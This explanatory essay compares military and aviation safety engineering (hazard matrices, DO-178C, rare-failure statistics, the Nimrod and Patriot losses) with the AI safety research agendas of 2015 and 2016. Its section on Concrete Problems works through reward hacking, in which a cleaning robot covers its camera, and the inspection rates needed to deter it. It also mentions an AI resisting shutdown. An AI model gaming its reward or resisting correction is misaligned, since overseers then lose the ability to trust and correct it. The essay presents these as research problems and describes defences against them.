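# How Early AI Safety Research Agendas Were Received in Defense, Aerospace and Applied Engineering

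## How engineers kept aircraft and weapons safe before machine learning

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In 2015 and 2016, several groups of AI researchers published agendas for the field, mostly lists of open technical problems. The best known, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), dealt with accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behavior from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. An accident here means unintended and harmful behavior that arises from poor system design, not misuse by a malicious person.

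Engineers who build aircraft, missiles and nuclear plants had been preventing accidents for decades when the first AI safety research agendas appeared. They had regulators who could take a product out of service, contractually binding standards, and views from experience about what tests can prove. This background explains much of what they accepted or rejected in the agendas.

### Hazards and how to rank them

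System safety is the discipline of finding hazards in a whole system and removing or limiting them, from first design to final disposal. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, sets the US military's rules for this work. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned and harmful event, called a mishap. For example, a worn fuel seal is a hazard because it could lead to a fire, which would be a mishap. Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is.

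Analysts grade severity in four steps. A Catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a Negligible one costs less than $100,000 and nobody misses a day's work. They grade probability in five steps, from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. The two grades together give a risk level:

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
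|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

For example, the engine controller on an unmanned aircraft might shut down over a town. The crash could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the analysts judge a shutdown unlikely but possible within the life of one aircraft, its probability is Remote, the entry is 1D and the risk is Serious. A representative of the people who will fly the aircraft must then formally concur before the responsible official accepts the risk. If the engineers add an independent backup controller and bring the odds below one in a million, the entry becomes 1E and the risk drops to Medium. A hazard that could kill cannot be rated below Medium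 until the designers remove it altogether, and training and warning labels do not count as removal.

According to a 2005 briefing to the NDIA, a US defense industry association, a committee settled on the one-in-a-million threshold without any deep derivation, and the number came from munitions work, where it had seemed out of reach.

The department also ranks the remedies. The first choice is to design the hazard out. The next is to change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe, followed by adding a protective device and then a warning device. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a program should avoid relying on them alone for hazards in the two worst severity grades.

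Software does not fit this scheme well. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but the Department of Defense concedes that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data." It therefore uses the software's degree of control over the hardware instead of probability. The top category is autonomous software, where nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent a mishap. If such software could also kill someone, the development program must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. A program that skips any of this work must record the risk as High, and its manager must either fund the missing work or request formal acceptance of the risk.

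Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. A missile seeker built to a specification for desert conditions can pass verification but fail validation if the army has to fight in snow. In test and evaluation (T&E), the military tries a system out and judges from the results whether it is effective, suitable and safe. Civil aircraft need certification, a regulator's formal finding that they meet the safety rules. All this work is meant to produce assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave as required.

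### Tracing a requirement to code and tests

Civil aviation has the most demanding process for software. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, published the current version of its software guidance, DO-178C, in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way to show that airborne software meets the rules. The work required depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Level A, the strictest, covers software that could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety.

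The core of the method is linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pulls hard on the control column. The developers turn that into a software requirement, then into a more detailed one (compare the force reading with a threshold, and ignore the reading if the sensor reports a fault), and then into a few lines of code. Testers write cases from the requirements, for forces below, at and above the threshold. A reviewer can then follow the links in either direction to check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

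The testers then measure which parts of the code their tests ran. Code that no test reached suggests a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. At Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "disconnect if the force is high and the sensor is valid," that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

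This routine fails at its middle links when applied to a trained neural network. Developers choose the network's structure and collect examples, and an optimization procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes a detailed requirement for what a runway looks like, and no number in the network can be traced to a particular requirement. Measuring coverage hardly helps, because the program that runs the network is mostly repeated arithmetic and a single image may exercise nearly every line. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) wrote in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey for the Pentagon from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that "there is no procedural logic to be traced." They concluded that the training data would itself need verification and validation.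 Developers can still trace the ordinary code around the network, but not the learned part, which makes the decisions.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Engineers can establish ordinary levels of reliability without the tracing by testing the finished system for long enough. They can't establish the levels that aviation demands this way, because the tests would take too long.

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on λ is the rate that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand hours without failure therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than about one per 333 hours.

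Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by test would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one copy of the system running day and night. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained why the requirement is still reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours over its life, one thirtieth of the hours the test would need.

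Statisticians had long known the 3/n rule, and two papers from 1993 showed that engineers could not get around it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for a first failure is more than a million years if one copy is tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once.

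Engineers could also try to meet a reliability target by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% after six bugs were fixed. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. That estimate depends on the failures being independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if shared errors occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably show none, and engineers would believe the system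 about three hundred times safer than it was. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. For an observer who begins in ignorance, a program that has run t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A strong prior belief would shorten the test, but it needs justification, and a good record on earlier projects provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of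 ten, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which is respectable for a business but far too low for a flight control system.

Neither paper denied that extremely reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini noted that Bell's telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until the large outage of January 1990. But it is difficult to know before software goes into use that it will be that reliable.

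Engineers therefore rely on evidence about the design as well as on tests. They keep critical functions small and separate, change trusted designs in small steps, and add monitors that share as little as possible with the system they watch. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, is practical only for systems designed with such proof in mind. Engineers can also reduce how much they depend on software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for British nuclear plants allowed no one to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate protective equipment. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, observed that the military services field explosives based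 on analyses that put the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, since nobody could test for probabilities that low.

How much this kind of evidence proves has long been disputed. The committee behind DO-178 declined to set numerical failure rates for software because, in its view, no available method gave trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they thought the basic message still held. Some colleagues had meanwhile cited their argument to defend the regulators, reasoning that it is right not to ask for a number that cannot be shown. Littlewood and Strigini replied that following good practice does not guarantee the result,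 and that the industry had collected little hard evidence on how well its practices work. Their argument is stronger, because without such evidence nobody can tell which practices to carry over to a new kind of software.

Faster computers have only partly eased the problem. Engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of operation, but they then have to trust both the simulator and the program that checks each answer. The 3/n rule also assumes that test conditions resemble real use. Sparrow and colleagues warned that nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will face each situation, even without an enemy choosing the situations.

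### The safety case, and how one failed

A safety case combines tests, analyses, proofs and operating history into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers need one when no single test can show this. Britain adopted safety cases earlier than the United States did. Its Ministry of Defence came to require contractors to argue that the particular system they were delivering was safe enough, whereas older standards had mostly prescribed how to build one.

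The best-known failure of the method is also British. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), said in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

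The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find the kind of danger that destroyed XV230, and the inquiry concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave, in a summary reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became an exercise in paperwork and ticking boxes.

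That assumption misapplies the 3/n inference. A fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire would have shown only that fires were probably rarer than one in 100,000 hours. The safety case was supposed to supply evidence that the flying record could not, but its writers used that record as a reason not to look for hazards.

Proposals to rename the documents "risk cases" and keep them short followed the inquiry. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article from the safety consultancy Risktec, lists six principles for such cases, including that they should be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. "Home-grown" is the most relevant to the Nimrod, because people who know the machine are better placed to notice a hot pipe near a fuel line than people who know the template. The organization that wants the system approved still usually writes the argument for approving it, which is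 a deeper weakness.

### Autonomous weapons as an accident problem

The Pentagon was treating autonomy as a source of accidents well before the AI agendas appeared. In November 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The stated aim was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. The directive lists many possible causes, including coding errors, confusion between operator and machine, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. It called for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic testing and evaluation, and, as Haugh and colleagues noted, it warned of "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings. The January 2023 revision kept the aim of preventing unintended engagements and added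 requirements for AI, including consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI.

Paul Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and helped write the directive. He later moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, where he developed the accident argument at length. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published in February 2016, he set aside law and ethics and examined what happens when a weapon that works properly under most conditions stops doing so.

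Scharre argued that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A weapon that needs human approval before each engagement stops when no one gives it. A supervised weapon keeps going until the supervisor notices the fault, understands it and intervenes. A fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type, with the same flaw, might do so at the same time. Scharre called this the risk of mass fratricide. It has no close parallel among human soldiers, who seldom all make the same mistake at once.

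Scharre doubted that better testing could remove the danger of accidents with autonomous weapons. He based this view on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He added that safety devices may make things worse by adding more parts. Scharre held that autonomous weapons would have both properties, so militaries could reduce the risk but never eliminate it. He recommended keeping a human in the loop wherever possible and combining human judgment with machine speed.

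The usual example was Patriot, the US Army's air defense missile. The Army began developing it in the 1960s to shoot down airplanes and later adapted it to intercept missiles as well, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

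The Tornado case is evidence against part of Scharre's argument. There was a human in the loop, and the crew chose to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information beyond the machine's mistaken label. A person can act as a fail-safe only with enough time and some independent information. Scharre's acknowledgments include John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, who had spent years studying how crews work with Patriot. CNAS published Hawley's own account, *Patriot Wars* (2017), the following January.

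Critics note that Perrow's theory predicts accidents will happen but not how often, so it is hard to refute and of limited use to an engineer choosing between two designs. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations," such as aircraft carrier crews, reply that good training and a habit of reporting small errors can keep complex operations safe for long periods. *Machine Failing* (2024) adds procurement as a third explanation. If a system's operators cannot comment until final testing, their comments come too late to change the basic design.

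An earlier Patriot failure seems to have been the result of a slow repair more than an inevitable accident. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, far longer than its designers had expected. A small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, so the radar searched the wrong place for an incoming Scud missile. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

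By the spring of 2016, a small community was working on such questions. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had spoken in 2014 about catastrophic accidents in complex systems and their implications for human control of weapons. In April 2016, the institute convened an expert meeting that included Scharre, according to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared two months later. Scharre's report mentioned the AI safety literature in a footnote. He wrote that a future machine with general intelligence might adapt to situations that would defeat a rigid weapon, but would bring other and perhaps more serious dangers. He referred readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for more on those dangers.

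## What the AI safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 proposed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter released afterward called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and more than 8,000 people signed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the accompanying list of research topics with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president.

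*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. It divided the computer science into four areas: verification ("Did I build the system right?"); validity ("Did I build the right system?"); security, or keeping outsiders from manipulating the system; and control, or what people can still do once a faulty system is running. Engineers had long distinguished the first two as verification and validation.

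### What FLI borrowed from formal methods

Russell and colleagues drew much of their material on verification from existing work on high-assurance software. Their main example was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had proved mathematically that it matched its specification. They also cited two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. HACMS built software tools based on formal methods, and SAFE designed hardware and software together to rule out common security flaws. They drew on control engineering for the theory of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, as an autopilot does. They hoped that designers could build AI systems from separate components and verify the whole system by combining proofs about each component.

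Russell and colleagues also explained why such proofs would be harder for AI. A proof about ordinary software refers to a known machine, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. For systems that learn, statistical learning theory can guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that a learned rule has an error rate of at most ε, but they noted that a meaningful guarantee requires a prohibitively large sample.

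A textbook version of the guarantee shows how many examples it can require. Suppose a program picks one rule from N candidates, and the rule fits all of its m training examples. The guarantee holds once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the highest error rate allowed and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With a single candidate and 95% confidence, this is the 3/n rule, because ln 20 is about 3. But a neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which makes ln N about 22 million. Guaranteeing at most one error in a thousand would require about 22 billion examples. Networks usually do far better than this bound, but this has been observed rather than proved. The guarantee also assumes that the examples come from the same conditions as later use.

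Validity concerns the harm a system can do even when it has been proved to meet its requirements. Russell and colleagues wrote the typical theorem as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behavior satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false, as with the missile seeker built for the desert and used in snow. It can also do harm if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

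In discussing control, Russell and colleagues singled out vehicles and weapons platforms as systems over which people may want to keep "meaningful human control," and cited a 2014 UNIDIR report on autonomous weapons. Scharre was working on the same question from the military side.

The second half of the document applied the same four headings to hypothetical systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Such a system might resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task. If it could rewrite itself, it would need some reason to trust the new version, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from simply proving its own soundness. Russell and colleagues defended a modest investment in these problems by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

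### The more theoretical agenda

Many of these long-term problems came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley. MIRI had released its own agenda in December 2014 and later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, a 2014 post that MIRI updated in 2016, explains the change.

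Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of their topics were mathematical. Logical uncertainty, for example, is about how confident a reasoner should be in the result of a calculation it has not finished. Work on realistic world-models studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. Vingean reflection is about how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The most practical topic was corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown.

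MIRI worked at this level because little was known about the design of smarter-than-human systems, and it wanted principles that would hold for any design. An engineer trained in system safety would find such principles hard to use, because a hazard analysis starts from a particular machine and MIRI had none to analyze. On the other hand, if smarter-than-human systems are possible, waiting for a finished design may leave too little time to solve the basic problems.

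### Where the 2015 grants went

FLI also made grants. After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research, as GiveWell reported in *Future of Life Institute grant*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, recommended a further $1,186,000. In July 2015 FLI announced its first round of grants, which totaled $6.5 million for 37 researchers, according to its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The funded projects ranged from work on forecasting and law to a summer program for gifted high school students. A minority dealt with verification or detecting unfamiliar situations.

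The grant for the verification project closest to aerospace went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University. *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Kumar, 2016) gave the project's title as "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems" and the amount as $200,000. In a cyber-physical system, software controls something physical, and the project's summary named cars and aircraft. The results FLI listed included major contributions to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

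Another team planned to write programs that reason with probabilities, along with machine-checked proofs that the programs follow the laws of probability. A third wanted fast approximate reasoning that comes with a certificate of its accuracy. A fourth worked on proof software for agents that reason about their own modifications.

Etopia News (2015) reported a grant to Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for work on anomaly detection and explanation. FLI's summary of the project describes work on "unknown unknowns," the aspects of the world that an AI system's model omits. The team proposed algorithms that would detect unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions, and then choose the most useful of those left. Other grantees proposed to test a learned system's assumptions while it runs and switch to a fallback when those assumptions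 fail, or to estimate how far to trust a neural network's answer on a given image.

At least one aerospace company also took part in the program. In November 2015 Dragos Margineantu of Boeing ran a workshop on embedded machine learning with Dietterich and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. The workshop's topics included verification and validation, and FLI listed it among the workshops FLI had funded.

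### Concrete Problems and its cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the paper that later readers cited most. They set aside superintelligence and wrote about accidents with the machine learning methods of the day. They reported no new experiments, aiming instead to collect scattered earlier work and propose experiments that others could start at once. An FLI grant had paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on the paper.

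"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, a problem called scalable oversight. Or the objective may be fine and the learning itself causes the harm, through unsafe exploration or conditions that differ from those in training. The paper illustrated all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Most of the discussion concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more of a numerical reward.

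**Side effects.** A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its way, because the objective does not include the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but no one can list everything in an office that a robot might damage.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The obvious version measures how much the room has changed from its starting state, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This version still needs a careful definition of "doing nothing", since a robot that stops acting while holding a heavy box may drop it.

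"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalizing a robot's ability to influence its surroundings, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The standard measure of influence, empowerment, counts how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. A button that cuts power to a million homes offers only two outcomes, pressed or not pressed, so it scores a single bit despite its large effect. The paper also suggested learning the penalty from many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad in nearly all of them, or leaving the robot uncertain about what people value. According to the paper, none of these methods would replace extensive testing or a designer's study of how a particular product can fail.

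A robot can also engage in **reward hacking**, earning its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. Suppose it gets 100 points whenever its camera shows no mess. It loses 50 points for the time and energy it takes to clean the office, but only 1 for covering the camera.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Robot's score | True value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the office | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
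| Cover the camera | 100 | 1 | 99 | −1 |

A program that maximizes its score will cover the camera, leaving the owner 51 points worse off than if it had cleaned. More training does not help, because covering the camera is the correct solution to the problem as stated. A weak learner that never tried covering the camera would clean the office and pass every test, and the fault would appear only when a better learner replaced it.

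In one earlier experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues traced such cases to general causes. Sensors give only a partial view of the goal, more complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit, and a measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so when a system optimizes for it. For example, a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain.

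"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered about ten tentative remedies for reward hacking. One was to cap the reward, though the paper conceded that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. In the example above, with a cap of 60, cleaning scores 10 and covering the camera scores 59. Another was to combine several measures of success. This is a form of redundancy, and it has the weakness that Knight and Leveson found in redundant software, because one trick may fool all the measures together. A second learning system could search for situations that score well but that a person would judge bad. Designers could plant "trip wires," deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when the system uses them. They could also isolate the code that computes the reward and formally verify parts of it.

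**Scalable oversight.** Suppose the owner inspects the office on a random fraction p of days and cancels the reward when she finds a mess. Covering the camera now earns 99 − 100p on average, so cleaning, which earns 50, pays better only if she inspects on more than 49% of days. If she also deducts 400 points each time she finds a mess, the average falls to 99 − 500p, and inspecting one day in ten is enough to make cleaning the better choice. This works only if the robot cannot fool her as well as the camera, and if its training includes enough inspections to learn from.

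Amodei and colleagues wanted programs to learn more from such rare checks. Their robot has to throw out candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone, and it cannot check with a person about every object. They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the program receives its true reward on only a small share of occasions and learns to use signals that predict it and are easier to obtain. A first experiment might reveal the reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, to test whether the program learns almost as fast as with full information. In another approach, a high-level program assigns subtasks and rewards lower-level programs for completing them, so that people need to judge only the overall result.

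**Safe exploration.** A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers usually prevent dangerous actions with a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well if the designers know every danger in advance, but Amodei and colleagues thought that was unlikely for a system running a power grid.

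"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called safe exploration the most studied of its five problems. A program can start from human demonstrations or practice in simulation. It can optimize for the worst case instead of the average. It can explore freely inside a region known to be safe, or take only actions from which a trusted controller could still recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as it has room to pull out. The last two ideas are the closest in the paper to established engineering practice, because a simple, trusted component limits a complicated one.

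**Distributional shift.** Methods that the robot learned on a factory floor, such as using harsh chemicals, may do damage in an office. The worst failures are silent ones, in which the system is wrong but highly confident. In an interview that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016), Amodei said he had seen this in speech recognition. A system trained on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers did terribly on accents and noise.

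One statistical remedy gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If offices make up 10% of the training images but will make up half of the robot's work, each office image counts five times and each factory image about 0.56 times. The method fails when the training data contain no offices, since the weight would have to be infinite. It also assumes that the right answer for a given image is the same in both places, and nobody can test that without labeled examples from the new place. Amodei and colleagues considered this untestable assumption especially worrying for safety because it can lead to silent failure. They preferred methods that make weaker assumptions, or that estimate a system's error rate from unlabeled data. A system that detects unfamiliar conditions could ask a person for help or fall back on a cautious policy.

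Unlike the Pentagon's system safety standard, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has no severity grades, target failure rates, or procedure for deciding who may accept a remaining risk. It treats safety mostly as a property of the learning program, a focus that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized. But a hazard analyst could use its list of causes directly. One of them, an objective that omits something important, is a design fault that no standard for conventional software had needed to describe in quite that form.

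### What Concrete Problems took from aviation

Amodei and colleagues knew of the engineering work. In a short survey of related fields, they praised the cyber-physical systems community for an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the federal aircraft collision avoidance system. Platzer co-wrote one of the papers they cited for this. They added that the community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification "is often not feasible."

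They gave no reason for that judgment in the survey, but Russell and colleagues had already given two: the designer knows the environment only in part, and guarantees about learned behavior require too many examples. A collision avoidance system is much easier to prove things about, because aircraft obey known equations of motion and the requirement that they stay apart is easy to write down. The cleaning robot is harder because nobody has equations for an office or a formal definition of a mess.

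The same survey described MIRI's work as more philosophical, with little application to current machine learning. In his interview, Amodei said his disagreement with researchers who worry about superintelligence was tactical. He thought side effects and reward hacking in a very powerful system might well produce the disasters they feared, but he wanted problems he could test now, so that he could use each experiment to correct the next. He also said that Oren Etzioni, a prominent skeptic of long-term AI risk, had approved of the paper. The paper's concreteness probably did more than its list of problems to win over people who had dismissed the subject as speculation.

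### Two formulations by engineers

Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM, published a definition of safety for machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), five months before *Concrete Problems*. He cited an FLI article as his first reference but took his main ideas from the general literature on engineering safety.

He defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because of missing information that someone could in principle obtain.

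Varshney argued that standard machine learning deals only with risk. It chooses the model h with the smallest average loss on m training examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. A low average doesn't show how the model will perform on inputs from a different source, or on rare inputs that the training data barely cover. It is also a poor guide for a clinic that will use the model on only a handful of patients. And L usually measures prediction error, not injury or loss of life. Varshney thought average loss was good enough for choosing a news story or a video compression rate, but not for medical diagnosis, loans or prison sentences.

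He then matched four engineering strategies to machine learning:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard, as when an airship's builders fill it with something other than hydrogen. In machine learning, designers can use models that people can read, and leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome.
- **Safety reserves** work like the extra strength in a bridge. Designers choose the model whose worst shortfall, over all plausible conditions, is smallest.
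- **Safe fail** means that a failure does no harm, as with a fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- **Procedural safeguards** include audits, training and warnings, along with open data and software interfaces that help users avoid mistakes.

A safety reserve can change which model is chosen. Suppose one diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, while another errs on 5% and 8%. The best achievable error rates are 2% at A and 6% at B. If 90% of the training data come from A, the first model has the lower average error, 3.8% against 5.3%. But its error rate at B is 14 percentage points above the best achievable rate, while the second model is never more than 3 points above it at either hospital. The second model is therefore the safer choice for a hospital that does not know whether it resembles A or B.

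Varshney also warned of a weakness in safe fail. Models usually have low confidence near the boundary between two answers, so designers tend to send those cases to a person. Where training data are missing, however, the boundary's position is little more than a guess, and a model may have high confidence in a case far from it without good reason. He advised always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

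His four strategies overlap with the Pentagon's order of remedies, but he did not rank them or report any experiments. A readable model is safer only if someone competent reads it. In October 2016 he extended the definition to cyber-physical systems in a longer paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*.

The other formulation came from formal methods. Three Berkeley researchers wrote the paper in response to a call for papers from a June 2016 workshop in Pittsburgh, published it that July and revised it in October 2017. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) began with the three inputs a verification program needs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ that the system should have. The program returns yes, or it returns no and usually a counterexample. The paper argued that all three inputs are hard to provide for AI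 systems.

Seshia and colleagues listed five challenges in verifying AI systems, and a self-driving car in city traffic illustrates three of them. Engineers who verify a chip can let its environment do anything within stated limits and check that the chip still works. If engineers verifying the car let other drivers do anything, the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. The car is just as hard to describe as the traffic, because it contains a neural network with thousands of parameters or more and may keep learning after delivery. No one can write a formal property that separates pedestrians from everything else on the street. The other two challenges are the lack of fast enough tools for checking such systems and the lack of methods for building them correctly from the start.

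One proposal was that engineers who lacked a formal property for the neural network should specify the behavior of the whole car instead. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write formally and does not mention machine learning. This avoids the traceability gap that a neural network creates under DO-178C. But the car has to check the distance with its own sensors, so if they miss a pedestrian, the check will too.

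For the environment, they proposed that designers identify the assumptions the proof needs (φ in the FLI document) and have the car monitor whether they still hold as it drives. For testing, they recommended falsification, in which a program searches for the conditions that bring the system closest to breaking its requirement. Engineers had already used this on industrial automotive systems, and the failures it finds can serve as new training examples.

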